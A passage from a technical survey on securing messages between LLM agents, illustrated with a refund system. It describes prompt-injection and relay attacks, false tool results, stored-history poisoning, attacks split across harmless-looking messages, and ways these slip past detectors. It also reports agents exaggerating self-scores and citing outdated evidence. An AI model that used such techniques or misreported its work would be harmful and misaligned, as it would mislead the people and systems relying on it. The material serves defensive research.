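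The formula explains why the mark is so robust. Noise half as large as the model's own numbers raises s by 12 percent, so it should lower a layer's score by about 11 percent. The reported scores fell by about 10 percent in the layers that Beheshti and Xu attacked this way. The average score would have to fall by 97 percent to drop below the threshold.

Beheshti and Xu identified all 17 attacked layers with no false alarms among the other 19, but they did this by comparing clean and attacked versions of the same 500 caches. A receiver can't make that comparison because it has only the version that arrives.

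A plain HMAC would detect every change in the table. Beheshti and Xu report that an HMAC by Luís Brito and Carlos Baquero accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. But Beheshti and Xu object that a compromised agent can tag a malicious cache with its own key, so they also check for the marks of earlier agents. The first agent's mark remained in all 500 caches in normal operation, but in only 3 of 500 when the second agent discarded the first agent's work.

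A MAC could do this too. Each agent only adds to the cache, so the first agent's part stays the same and its tag would remain valid. Neither method detects a compromised agent that keeps the earlier cache and adds harmful content of its own. The mark's advantage over a MAC is that it survives harmless rounding, which would invalidate a tag.

The mark is also slower than an HMAC. For a cache of only 14 tokens, embedding the mark took 224 milliseconds and checking it took 154, and both times grow in proportion to length. A cache of 1,000 tokens would therefore take about 16 seconds to mark and 11 to check, though better code could reduce this a lot. Stored as 16-bit numbers, that larger cache would be about 147 megabytes, and a processor that hashes a gigabyte per second could compute an HMAC over it in 0.15 seconds.

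A replayed cache passed every time when the mark depended only on the sender's key. When Beheshti and Xu derived the mark from both the key and the user's question, only 1 of 500 caches replayed for a different question passed.

### Marks in an agent's choices

In *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026) hide a mark in an agent's actions to show who owns the agent behind a disputed log. Someone who copies a log can delete an attached tag, but can't as easily remove a pattern that runs through the actions.

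At each step the program computes an HMAC from the owner's secret key, a public session number and a rough category for each of the last three things the agent observed. The result divides the available actions into two groups with roughly equal total probability. One bit, derived from the owner's 8-bit identifier, determines which group becomes more likely:

P<sub>new</sub>(a) ∝ P(a) · e<sup>λ</sup> for actions in the favored group, and P(a) · e<sup>−λ</sup> for the others.

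The program uses the largest λ that keeps the KL divergence from the original distribution at or below 0.4. A divergence of 0.4 is a large change. If the two groups start at 50 percent each, the favored one rises to about 91 percent.

To check a log, the verifier computes how probable the recorded actions are under the owner's key and under many random keys. It then calculates a p-value as a conformal detector does, but with the random keys in place of untouched messages. It accepts the log as the owner's if p is at most 0.001. The shop therefore needs no record of normal behavior to control false alarms.

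Rahaman and colleagues tested the mark in a text-based household game and a simulated online shop. The verifier detected the mark in 47 of 50 marked logs from the game but only 17 of 30 from the shop, where many steps carried no usable evidence. With five logs combined, the verifier identified the right owner every time. It raised no false alarms on 80 unmarked logs.

The session number protects against forgery. An attacker studied 200 marked logs, learned which actions the mark made more likely, and rewrote 50 unmarked logs to match. Without a session number in the HMAC, 41 of the 50 forgeries passed as marked. With a new session number for each log, one passed. But when the attacker had already seen logs from the same sessions, 44 passed. Rahaman and colleagues prove that a forger who has seen only other sessions has at most a 0.1 percent chance of success per attempt, plus a negligible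 term for breaking HMAC.

The mark is a poor test for tampering because it often survives edits. After Rahaman and colleagues replaced 30 percent of the actions in each log, the verifier still found the mark in 28 of 50 logs, down from 46. They state that the scheme neither authenticates logs nor prevents replay. Marking added only about 0.01 seconds to a 4.6-second step, but its more serious drawback is that it changes how the agent acts. The shop could let a mark influence the order in which the review agent checks documents, but not whether it approves a claim.

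### Marks in control signals

Engineers also add marks to the measurements that machines send each other. In *A Unified Attack Detection Strategy for Multi-Agent Systems* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each agent sends its state twice. It multiplies each copy by a different random number, then adds another random number. The receiver knows these numbers, so it can undo both steps and compare the results.

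Suppose the state is 5. The sender transmits 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 and 10 × 5 + 40 = 90. If a relay reverses both signs, the receiver gets −13 and −90 and recovers −8 and −13. If the relay instead adds 10 to both numbers, the receiver recovers 10 and 6. In both cases the two recovered values differ, so the receiver detects even reversed signs, which no detector could find in the earlier remote-estimation example.

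The states also contain random noise, so the receiver compares the distributions of the two recovered values and raises an alarm if their KL divergence exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues prove that under attack this divergence grows without limit as the marks become larger, provided that the marks on one copy grow much faster than the marks on the other. The theorem doesn't give error rates for marks of a fixed size. The scheme doubles the number of values sent. A MAC would work poorly over a noisy connection because it would reject any value that the noise had changed even slightly.

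In *Quantifying Control Performance Loss for a Least Significant Bits Authentication Scheme*, Wolleswinkel and Ferrari (2026) hide a MAC in the measurement. The sensor computes an HMAC tag over the upper bits of each number and replaces the lowest L bits with the first L bits of the tag. Attaching the tag in the ordinary way would lengthen each message and require changes to the protocol, which is difficult in old industrial systems that can't stop for maintenance. With the hidden tag, an old controller can keep using the numbers while a separate detector checks them.

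The key changes with every message, which prevents replay. Because messages sometimes get lost, the detector tries r successive keys before it raises an alarm. An attacker that alters T measurements in a row stays undetected with a probability of at most

(1 − (1 − 2<sup>−L</sup>)<sup>r</sup>)<sup>T</sup>.

With L = 4 and r = 2, this is 12 percent for one measurement and about 7 in ten billion for ten. That may be enough protection for a turbine, where a harmful attack usually has to last for many steps, but not for refunds, where one altered message can do the harm.

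How much hidden bits degrade control depends on how the system stores numbers. In a simulated hydropower turbine with 16-bit floating-point numbers, four hidden bits increased the worst-case effect of disturbances by 2 percent. With a 16-bit fixed-point format, the volume of the region within which the system could fluctuate grew more than 800-fold.

The next table shows what each scheme takes from keys and what it takes from statistics.

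| Scheme | What depends on a key | What depends on statistics | Does it catch a small change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | Nothing | The chance that routes fail together | Yes, if most routes are honest |
| KVMark | The positions and signs of the mark | The score and its threshold | No |
| Mark in an agent's choices | The grouping of actions in each session | Evidence from many steps | No |
| Two marked copies of a state | The secret factors and offsets | The comparison of two noisy values | It depends on the size of the marks |
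| HMAC in the lowest bits | The tag | Nothing except the chance of a lucky guess | Usually: 88% of the time for one message with L = 4 and r = 2 |

### How much change a mark can survive

In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on how much editing any robust mark can survive in a message made of symbols from an alphabet of size q (q = 2 for bits).

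**Theorem.** If an attacker independently changes more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols, no test can reliably find the mark while almost never reporting one in unmarked messages.

In the proof, the attacker replaces every symbol with a random one. Each random symbol matches the original with probability 1/q, so on average the attacker changes a share 1 − 1/q of the message. The resulting string contains no information about the original, so a test would report a mark in it just as often as in a random string that never had one.

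For bits, the limit is one half. Francati and colleagues construct schemes that work for any smaller share of flipped bits, so the limit can't be lowered. An ordinary edit can reach it. In their tests, cropping and resizing images with a recent watermark flipped about half of the hidden bits and removed the mark, although the images looked intact.

The limit is of little use for text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 1 − 1/q is 99.999 percent, but real marks fail much earlier. For example, when Rahaman and colleagues deleted 30 percent of the steps from their logs, the verifier found the mark in only 13 of 50.

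The theorem doesn't restrict a receiver that rejects every message without a valid mark or tag. If a relay randomizes a marked message, it destroys the mark, and the receiver rejects the message. The limit matters if the payments agent also accepts unmarked messages, for example from companies that don't use the scheme, because the agent then can't tell whether a mark was erased or never there.

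## Messages that pass authentication and are still wrong

If every message to the payments agent carries a tag, and the payments endpoint checks the tag, recipient, time and nonce, a relay can no longer turn the denial of claim 4417 into an approval. But the shop may still pay the $80 by mistake.

An intruder may control the review agent, or the claimant may have deceived it. The error can also come from an orchestrator that writes the review agent's instructions. If the orchestrator reads the claimant's letter first, a sentence in the letter may make it leave out the rule that the receipt has to match the product. The orchestrator's program then adds a valid authentication tag to the incomplete instructions. Even a correct denial may have no effect if a false tool result persuades the payments agent that the shop has withdrawn it.

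Every tag in these cases is valid, because a tag protects the bytes only between the sender's program and the receiver's.

### Requirement lists that code can check

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a signature helps when a user's requirements pass through several agents. It used small synthetic tasks, such as choosing the settings for an access grant, whose answers could be checked exactly. Each request contained two mandatory requirements, some preferences, and background text that included a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule. The system handled each request in four steps.

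1. An orchestrator, the only agent that reads the request, writes a handoff, which is a message setting out the requirements and preferences.
2. A relay delivers the handoff to two workers and a merging agent.
3. Each worker proposes values for its share of the settings, and the merging agent turns the proposals into one decision.
4. In some versions, a checker compares the decision with the handoff. If it finds a violation, the merging agent gets one chance to repair the decision. If the checker objects again, the system does nothing.

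In the simplest versions, the handoff is free text or JSON and there is no checker. Another version adds a language model as the checker. In the remaining versions, the orchestrator writes a list of requirements. Each entry has an exact quote from the request and a formula that code can evaluate, such as "the two budgets add up to at most 10". Ordinary code then checks the decision. The list is unsigned in some of these versions and signed in others, and in a control version, the signed list is correct by construction.

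Chen and colleagues ran each version without an attacker, with a benign relay that shortened the handoff, and under three attacks. In the first attack, the relay weakened or removed a requirement. In the second, the attacker used a false tool result to tell a worker that the user had revised the requirement. In the third, the attacker used a false tool result to tell the merging agent to treat the requirement as optional. The table shows how often the small open model Qwen3-8B carried out a decision that broke a requirement.

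| Condition | JSON, no checker | Unsigned list, code checker | Signed list, code checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Relay shortens the handoff | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Relay rewrites a requirement | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0% |
| False tool result to a worker | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| False tool result to the merging agent | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Signed lists cut unsafe outcomes from 69.4 to 9.0 percent, averaged over the three attacks. The signature matters only when the relay rewrites a requirement. Without the signature, the code checks the decision against the forged requirement and detects no violation. In the other rows, the improvement comes from the code's check, and it is about as large with no attacker because Qwen3-8B often broke requirements on its own.

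Two other small models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, made fewer such mistakes. Without an attack, gpt-oss-20b broke a requirement in 2.8 percent of runs with plain JSON and 11.1 percent with signed lists, while gemma-4-12b did so in 8.3 and 16.7 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase for gpt-oss-20b to requirements that the orchestrator copied incorrectly and the code then enforced. For these two models, signed lists helped almost entirely by stopping the relay.

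The safer outcomes were mostly refusals. With no attack, Qwen3-8B reached a correct decision in 43.8 percent of runs with either plain JSON or signed lists, and with signed lists it did nothing in another 39.6 percent. When the relay rewrote a requirement, Qwen3-8B with signed lists refused in 97.9 percent of runs and never completed the task.

Chen and colleagues also compared the code with a language-model checker that saw the same list and decision. In the runs with false tool results, 61 first decisions broke a requirement. The code flagged 78.7 percent of them and the language model flagged 59.0 percent. On 28 correct decisions from runs without an attack, the language model's false-alarm rate was 43 percentage points higher than the code's. When the language model was the only checker and the relay had rewritten the handoff, it offered little protection because it also had only the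 forged version to compare with. Unsafe outcomes stayed at 52 percent with Qwen3-8B, 83 percent with gpt-oss-20b and 94 percent with gemma-4-12b.

Qwen3-8B never produced an unsafe outcome in these conditions when it had the correct list. The remaining 9.0 percent therefore came from mistakes the orchestrator made before the program signed the list.

### One line before signing

An attacker can cause such mistakes deliberately. Chen and colleagues added a single line to the text that the orchestrator reads. The line withdrew a requirement, reworded it or told the orchestrator to omit it. The signing program keeps only entries whose quotes appear word for word in the request, but this doesn't stop the attack. The attacker's line is now part of the request, so quotes from it pass the filter, and the filter can't detect a missing entry.

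| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outcomes, no attack | 14.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Unsafe outcomes, one line added before signing | 37.5% | 63.9% | 97.2% |
| The same attack with extra checks before signing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless requests that the extra checks refused | 45.8% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Change in correct outcomes on harmless requests | −8.3 points | −2.8 points | 0 points |

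Every unsafe outcome under this attack came from a list that was already wrong when the program signed it, so the signature protected the attacker's version from further changes.

The extra checks are rules in code that run between writing the list and signing it. The most useful one looks for words such as "must" in the request and refuses to sign if the list doesn't cover the sentences that contain them. It caught all 76 unsafe outcomes. The refusal rates overstate the harm done by refusing, because many of the refused requests would have failed anyway. Of the 22 harmless requests refused with Qwen3-8B, seven would have led to an unsafe outcome and 11 to no outcome, so only four refusals prevented a correct outcome.

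The zeros in the table are a best case. Chen and colleagues took some of the words the rules look for from the attack lines, and the attacker didn't adapt. An attacker who quotes the original sentence but changes a number in the formula would pass, as long as the new number stays within the allowed range.

Chen and colleagues recommend extracting requirements only from authenticated user input, or asking the user to confirm the list before signing. In the refund system, the orchestrator could build the list from the shop's refund policy before it opens the claimant's letter. The letter could still contain false evidence, but it couldn't change the rules for judging that evidence.

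### Eight defenses for stored conversations

A conversation that an agent reloads later can contain an edited record, a fabricated document or a hostile instruction. Giovanny and colleagues compared eight kinds of defense against such attacks. In one attack, someone edits the stored conversation so that the model appears to have answered earlier that 1 + 1 = 1. In another, the current prompt contains an instruction, formatted as a system message, to treat 1 + 1 = 1 as true.

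| Defense | Edited history detected | Override instruction detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cryptographic checks: hash, signed changes, hash with a ledger | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Four classic prompt-injection filters | 10% | 100% | 35–50% |
| Gate that refuses suspicious wording | Not tested | 100% | 40%, or 100% if the session contains command-like wording |
| Gates that separate instructions from data | Not tested | 100% | 0% |

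The gates in the last two rows belong to the eighth kind of defense. In a larger test, the hash check detected 126 of 126 edited histories with each of two models and flagged none of 600 clean sessions. When the attacker also replaced the saved hash, the check detected none of 20 edits, as expected for a hash without a key.

The classic filters raised false alarms because they react to phrases such as "peer-reviewed", which also appear in ordinary conversation. Each filter ran on only 20 harmless sessions, so the actual false-alarm rates could be anywhere from about 18 to 70 percent.

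To test fabricated sources, Giovanny and colleagues used ten sets of misleading passages from an earlier study. Without a defense, the model accepted the falsehood in seven of the ten cases. The cryptographic checks didn't help, because the passages arrived as new content and left the stored history unchanged. A separate check compares each document's source, role and time with a list of expected sources. With this check, the model accepted none of the falsehoods, because the passages had no source record. Misleading passages from a compromised source on the list would still have passed the check.

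The cryptographic checks worked perfectly against edited histories, the attack that had the least effect in these experiments. Without a defense, edited histories made the models accept the falsehood in at most 5.6 percent of their answers. With the override instruction, which the checks can't detect, the rates were 84 and 94 percent. But the falsehoods included statements like 1 + 1 = 1, which a model can recognize as wrong. An edited history may do far more damage if it changes the stored verdict on claim 4417, because the payments agent has no general knowledge that contradicts the new verdict.

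### How much the coverage theorem proves

Giovanny and colleagues explain these results with a theorem about which checks can detect which attacks. An application assembles a model's input from the stored history, outside content and the current instructions. An attack is atomic if it works through a single change to one of these parts.

**Coverage theorem (simplified).** The hash check flags every atomic attack on the stored history. The source check flags every atomic attack that brings in outside content with a missing or false source record. Neither check flags a session if the part it covers is intact.

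This follows almost entirely from the definitions. The hash check reads only the history, so it detects every edit to it and nothing else, provided that nobody can find two histories with the same hash. The source check flags false source records, and the theorem covers only attacks that have one. The list of attacks is complete by construction, as Giovanny and colleagues acknowledge, because the definition divides the input into three parts and assigns each atomic attack to one of them. The theorem is still a useful guide for a designer, but it doesn't show how many real attacks are atomic or how often a compromised source has correct records.

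Giovanny and colleagues also argue, in what they call an informal claim, that no detector outside the model can catch override instructions without false alarms. They consider two prompts that are worded differently but have the same effect on the model, and conclude that a detector can't tell them apart without running the model. But a detector can distinguish them by their wording, and it doesn't need to, because they have the same effect.

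A detector that reads only a message's text cannot always distinguish a legitimate instruction from an attack. "Approve this claim without a receipt" is legitimate if the shop's manager writes it and an attack if it comes from a claimant's letter. The detector must give both the same verdict, so it gets one wrong. A detector that also uses the writer's identity can get both right, and a tag provides that identity.

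Knowing the source of an instruction doesn't help if the attack contains no instruction. Giovanny and colleagues reworded their attack as an ordinary statement of fact. Without a defense, the model accepted the statement in 48.6 percent of its answers. With the two gates that had caused no false alarms, the rates were 49.5 and 47.7 percent.

The theorem does not cover an attack spread over several messages that each look harmless. In the refund system, one message might say that a carrier's scan counts as a return. Another might say that a particular carrier's scans appear a day late, and a third that the parcel for claim 4417 is with that carrier. Together they suggest that the customer has returned the product, although no single message says so.

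None of the checks raised an alarm in 120 sessions of this type, but that was also guaranteed by the design, since the attack used only pieces that each check would pass. It was not known in advance whether the pieces would mislead a model. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of answers that accepted the falsehood rose from 19.5 percent with three pieces to 34.1 percent with ten. With GLM-4.5-Air, the share was 17.7 percent with six pieces. A second construction, based on forged reasoning, never worked.

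### Claims with evidence attached

A receiver can ask for evidence instead of looking for suspicious content. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes Proof-Carrying Messages, in which an agent attaches signed records of its tool calls to the claims it makes.

1. Each tool call goes through a signing service that the agent can't control. For important calls, a separate trusted program runs the tool and reports the result, so the agent doesn't have to report on itself.
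2. The service adds each event to a log that the agent can't edit. A single signed hash covers the whole log, and about 20 more hashes are enough to prove that one record belongs to a log of a million.
3. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the records that support each claim, and the service signs the message with its evidence.
4. The receiver verifies the signatures and records, then sorts the claims into proven, unproven and failed ones. What the agent reports about itself is never enough to prove a claim.

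The first version supports four types of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved something, that the agent reached a certain server, and that it wrote a file with certain contents. It doesn't support many of the claims that matter in a refund system.

| Claim | What the records can prove |
|---|---|
| A manager approved this $80 refund | That this manager approved this request, if the message asks the receiver to check that the approval covers it |
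| The refund software passed its tests | That the test command finished without an error, but not that the tests were meaningful or that the code is still the same |
| The warehouse has the product | That the agent reached the warehouse's server, but not what the server answered |
| Nobody has refunded this claim before | Nothing, because the sender chooses which records to attach |
| The receipt belongs to a different product | Nothing, because this is a judgement and not a recorded event |

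The condition in the first row came from a failed test. An earlier version proved only that a person had approved some call, and left the receiver to check whether it matched the call being requested. A receiver that relied on the overall result would have accepted a $5 approval as support for a $50 request.

Ghosh tested the scheme on 926 messages from real runs, including 712 lies of 16 types. The verifier rejected 626 lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. A receiver that checked only the message signature accepted 643. Many of the lies involve tampering with the scheme's own evidence or permissions, so the totals depend heavily on the types Ghosh chose. The 192 lies about the content of a claim give a fairer comparison. The signature check accepted all of them and the new scheme accepted none. That result protects the shop only if the payments agent doesn't act on unproven claims.

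The 10 accepted lies had all been true once. In five, a test suite passed and then failed after someone changed the code, and the agent cited the earlier result. In the other five, the agent cited an old version of a file. The scheme therefore missed Ghosh's target of no accepted lies. It also proved 97.4 percent of honest claims instead of the intended 99 percent, because the log recorded a server's "not found" answer as a failed call. Receivers can reduce the problem of outdated evidence by setting an age limit. Ghosh also proposes a later version that attaches every subsequent record from the same run, so that receivers would see a newer failure.

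The scheme moves trust from the agent to the signing service. Anyone who controls that service, or steals its key, can make any claim pass the receiver's check, even a false one. The overhead is modest. A message with one claim is typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, the receiver checks it in about a millisecond, and the sender waits about a second for a log entry that covers its records.

A claim can do harm without describing a particular event, as when an agent exaggerates its own quality. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated a system that sends each task to the agent with the highest self-reported score. Three of the ten agents exaggerated, and they received every task. The average quality was 0.55, against 0.68 for a random choice and 0.95 when the scores were verified. In a small test with Claude models, self-reported scores led to an average rating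 of 8.90 out of 10, against 9.30 for a random choice. The effect depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much, and self-reported scores did worse than a random choice in only 10 of 36 simulated settings. Signing the scores would not have changed the result, because the exaggerating agents would have signed their own false scores.

### What detectors add to authenticated messages

Once receivers use authentication tags to reject messages the relay has changed, a detector has fewer real problems to find but still raises as many false alarms. The remaining problems come from compromised or deceived senders, so the shop should tune the detector to find those.

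Such a sender usually keeps sending messages, so the detector can collect evidence over time instead of judging each message alone. The running total of verdicts described earlier, which detected an increase in approvals from 61 to 75 percent, works this way. Tags make this kind of record more reliable. If a relay alters the review agent's messages, they fail the tag check, so they don't count against the agent or enter the data from which the shop learns what is normal. Without tags, the relay could keep altering messages until a rule like A-Trust's removed the honest agent.

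*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar combination to detect when someone replaces the model behind a valid key. The method compares the agent's documented properties with measurements such as its response time and how often it refuses requests. In the paper's example, an agent should answer within 200 milliseconds but takes 220. The paper notes that a busy server could also cause this delay, so such an alarm is a reason to investigate, not proof of a replacement.

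A compromised review agent can still avoid detection if it preserves the normal statistics of its messages. To limit the damage, the payments endpoint needs information that the review agent doesn't control. It could request the return status of claim 4417 from the warehouse and verify the warehouse's own tag on the response. An intruder in the review agent could then approve only claims for products that customers have returned. This check also depends on authentication, because a relay could forge an untagged response.

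### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that take little compute and give a definite result, and to let a language model read the message only after it passes them.

1. **Verify the tag.** This takes microseconds.
2. **Check the recipient, task, time, sequence number and nonce.** The endpoint should store a nonce only after the tag has passed. Otherwise a relay could send garbage with the nonce of a genuine message, and the endpoint would later reject the genuine one as a replay.
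3. **Check the evidence and the shop's rules in code.** For example, the refund must not exceed the purchase price, and the payment records must show no earlier refund.
4. **Run the statistical detector.** It now spends its time only on genuine messages that satisfy the rules. This matters most if the detector is a language model, which is slow and expensive.
5. **Let the payments agent's model read the message.** Ghosh recommends dropping rejected messages first and telling the model which claims are proven and which are only the sender's word.
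6. **Check the decision before the money moves.** The model may have read a genuine denial and followed a false tool result instead. Chen and colleagues used their code checker at this point.

The shop should reject any message with an invalid tag, however normal it looks, and still run the later checks on messages with valid tags. It should not average the results of the checks into one score, because a relay could then make up for an invalid tag with very ordinary wording.

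### Who handles a rejection

The right response depends on which check failed, so code should make the first decision and pass on the reason. The payments agent's model should not decide whether to accept a rejected message, because the message may contain instructions to accept it.

| What failed | First response | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | Drop the message and request it again over another route | Security staff, if the failure repeats |
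| Time, sequence number or nonce | Drop the message and check the payment records for an earlier payment | Security staff, if the failures form a pattern |
| Stored history | Restore the last verified version and log the change | The administrator of the store |
| Evidence or a rule | Return the message once with the violated rule, then hold the payment | A refund clerk |
| Detector | Hold the payment and compare the claim with the warehouse's record | A refund clerk |
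| Many alarms about one sender | Suspend the sender's key | Security staff |

Prakash proposes labelling failures by type so that software can choose a response. The software would try again after a connection problem, switch to a different agent if the first lacks a needed ability, and refer a violated limit to someone with more authority. It would accept results of doubtful quality with a warning, which may be reasonable for a summary but not for a payment that the shop can't easily recover.

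Asking the review agent to confirm a suspicious refund through another connection helps against a relay, but not against an intruder who controls the agent, because the intruder will confirm the refund. So when a detector flags an authenticated message, someone other than the agent, such as the warehouse or a clerk, has to confirm it.

When the endpoint rejects a message, it also has to suspend the automatic refund for unanswered claims, or a relay could still get its payment by damaging a denial. If a relay damages all 10,000 messages in a day, clerks can't examine each one, so the endpoint should report a single incident, pause automatic refunds and switch to another gateway. Staff can then deal with the relay instead of the individual claims.
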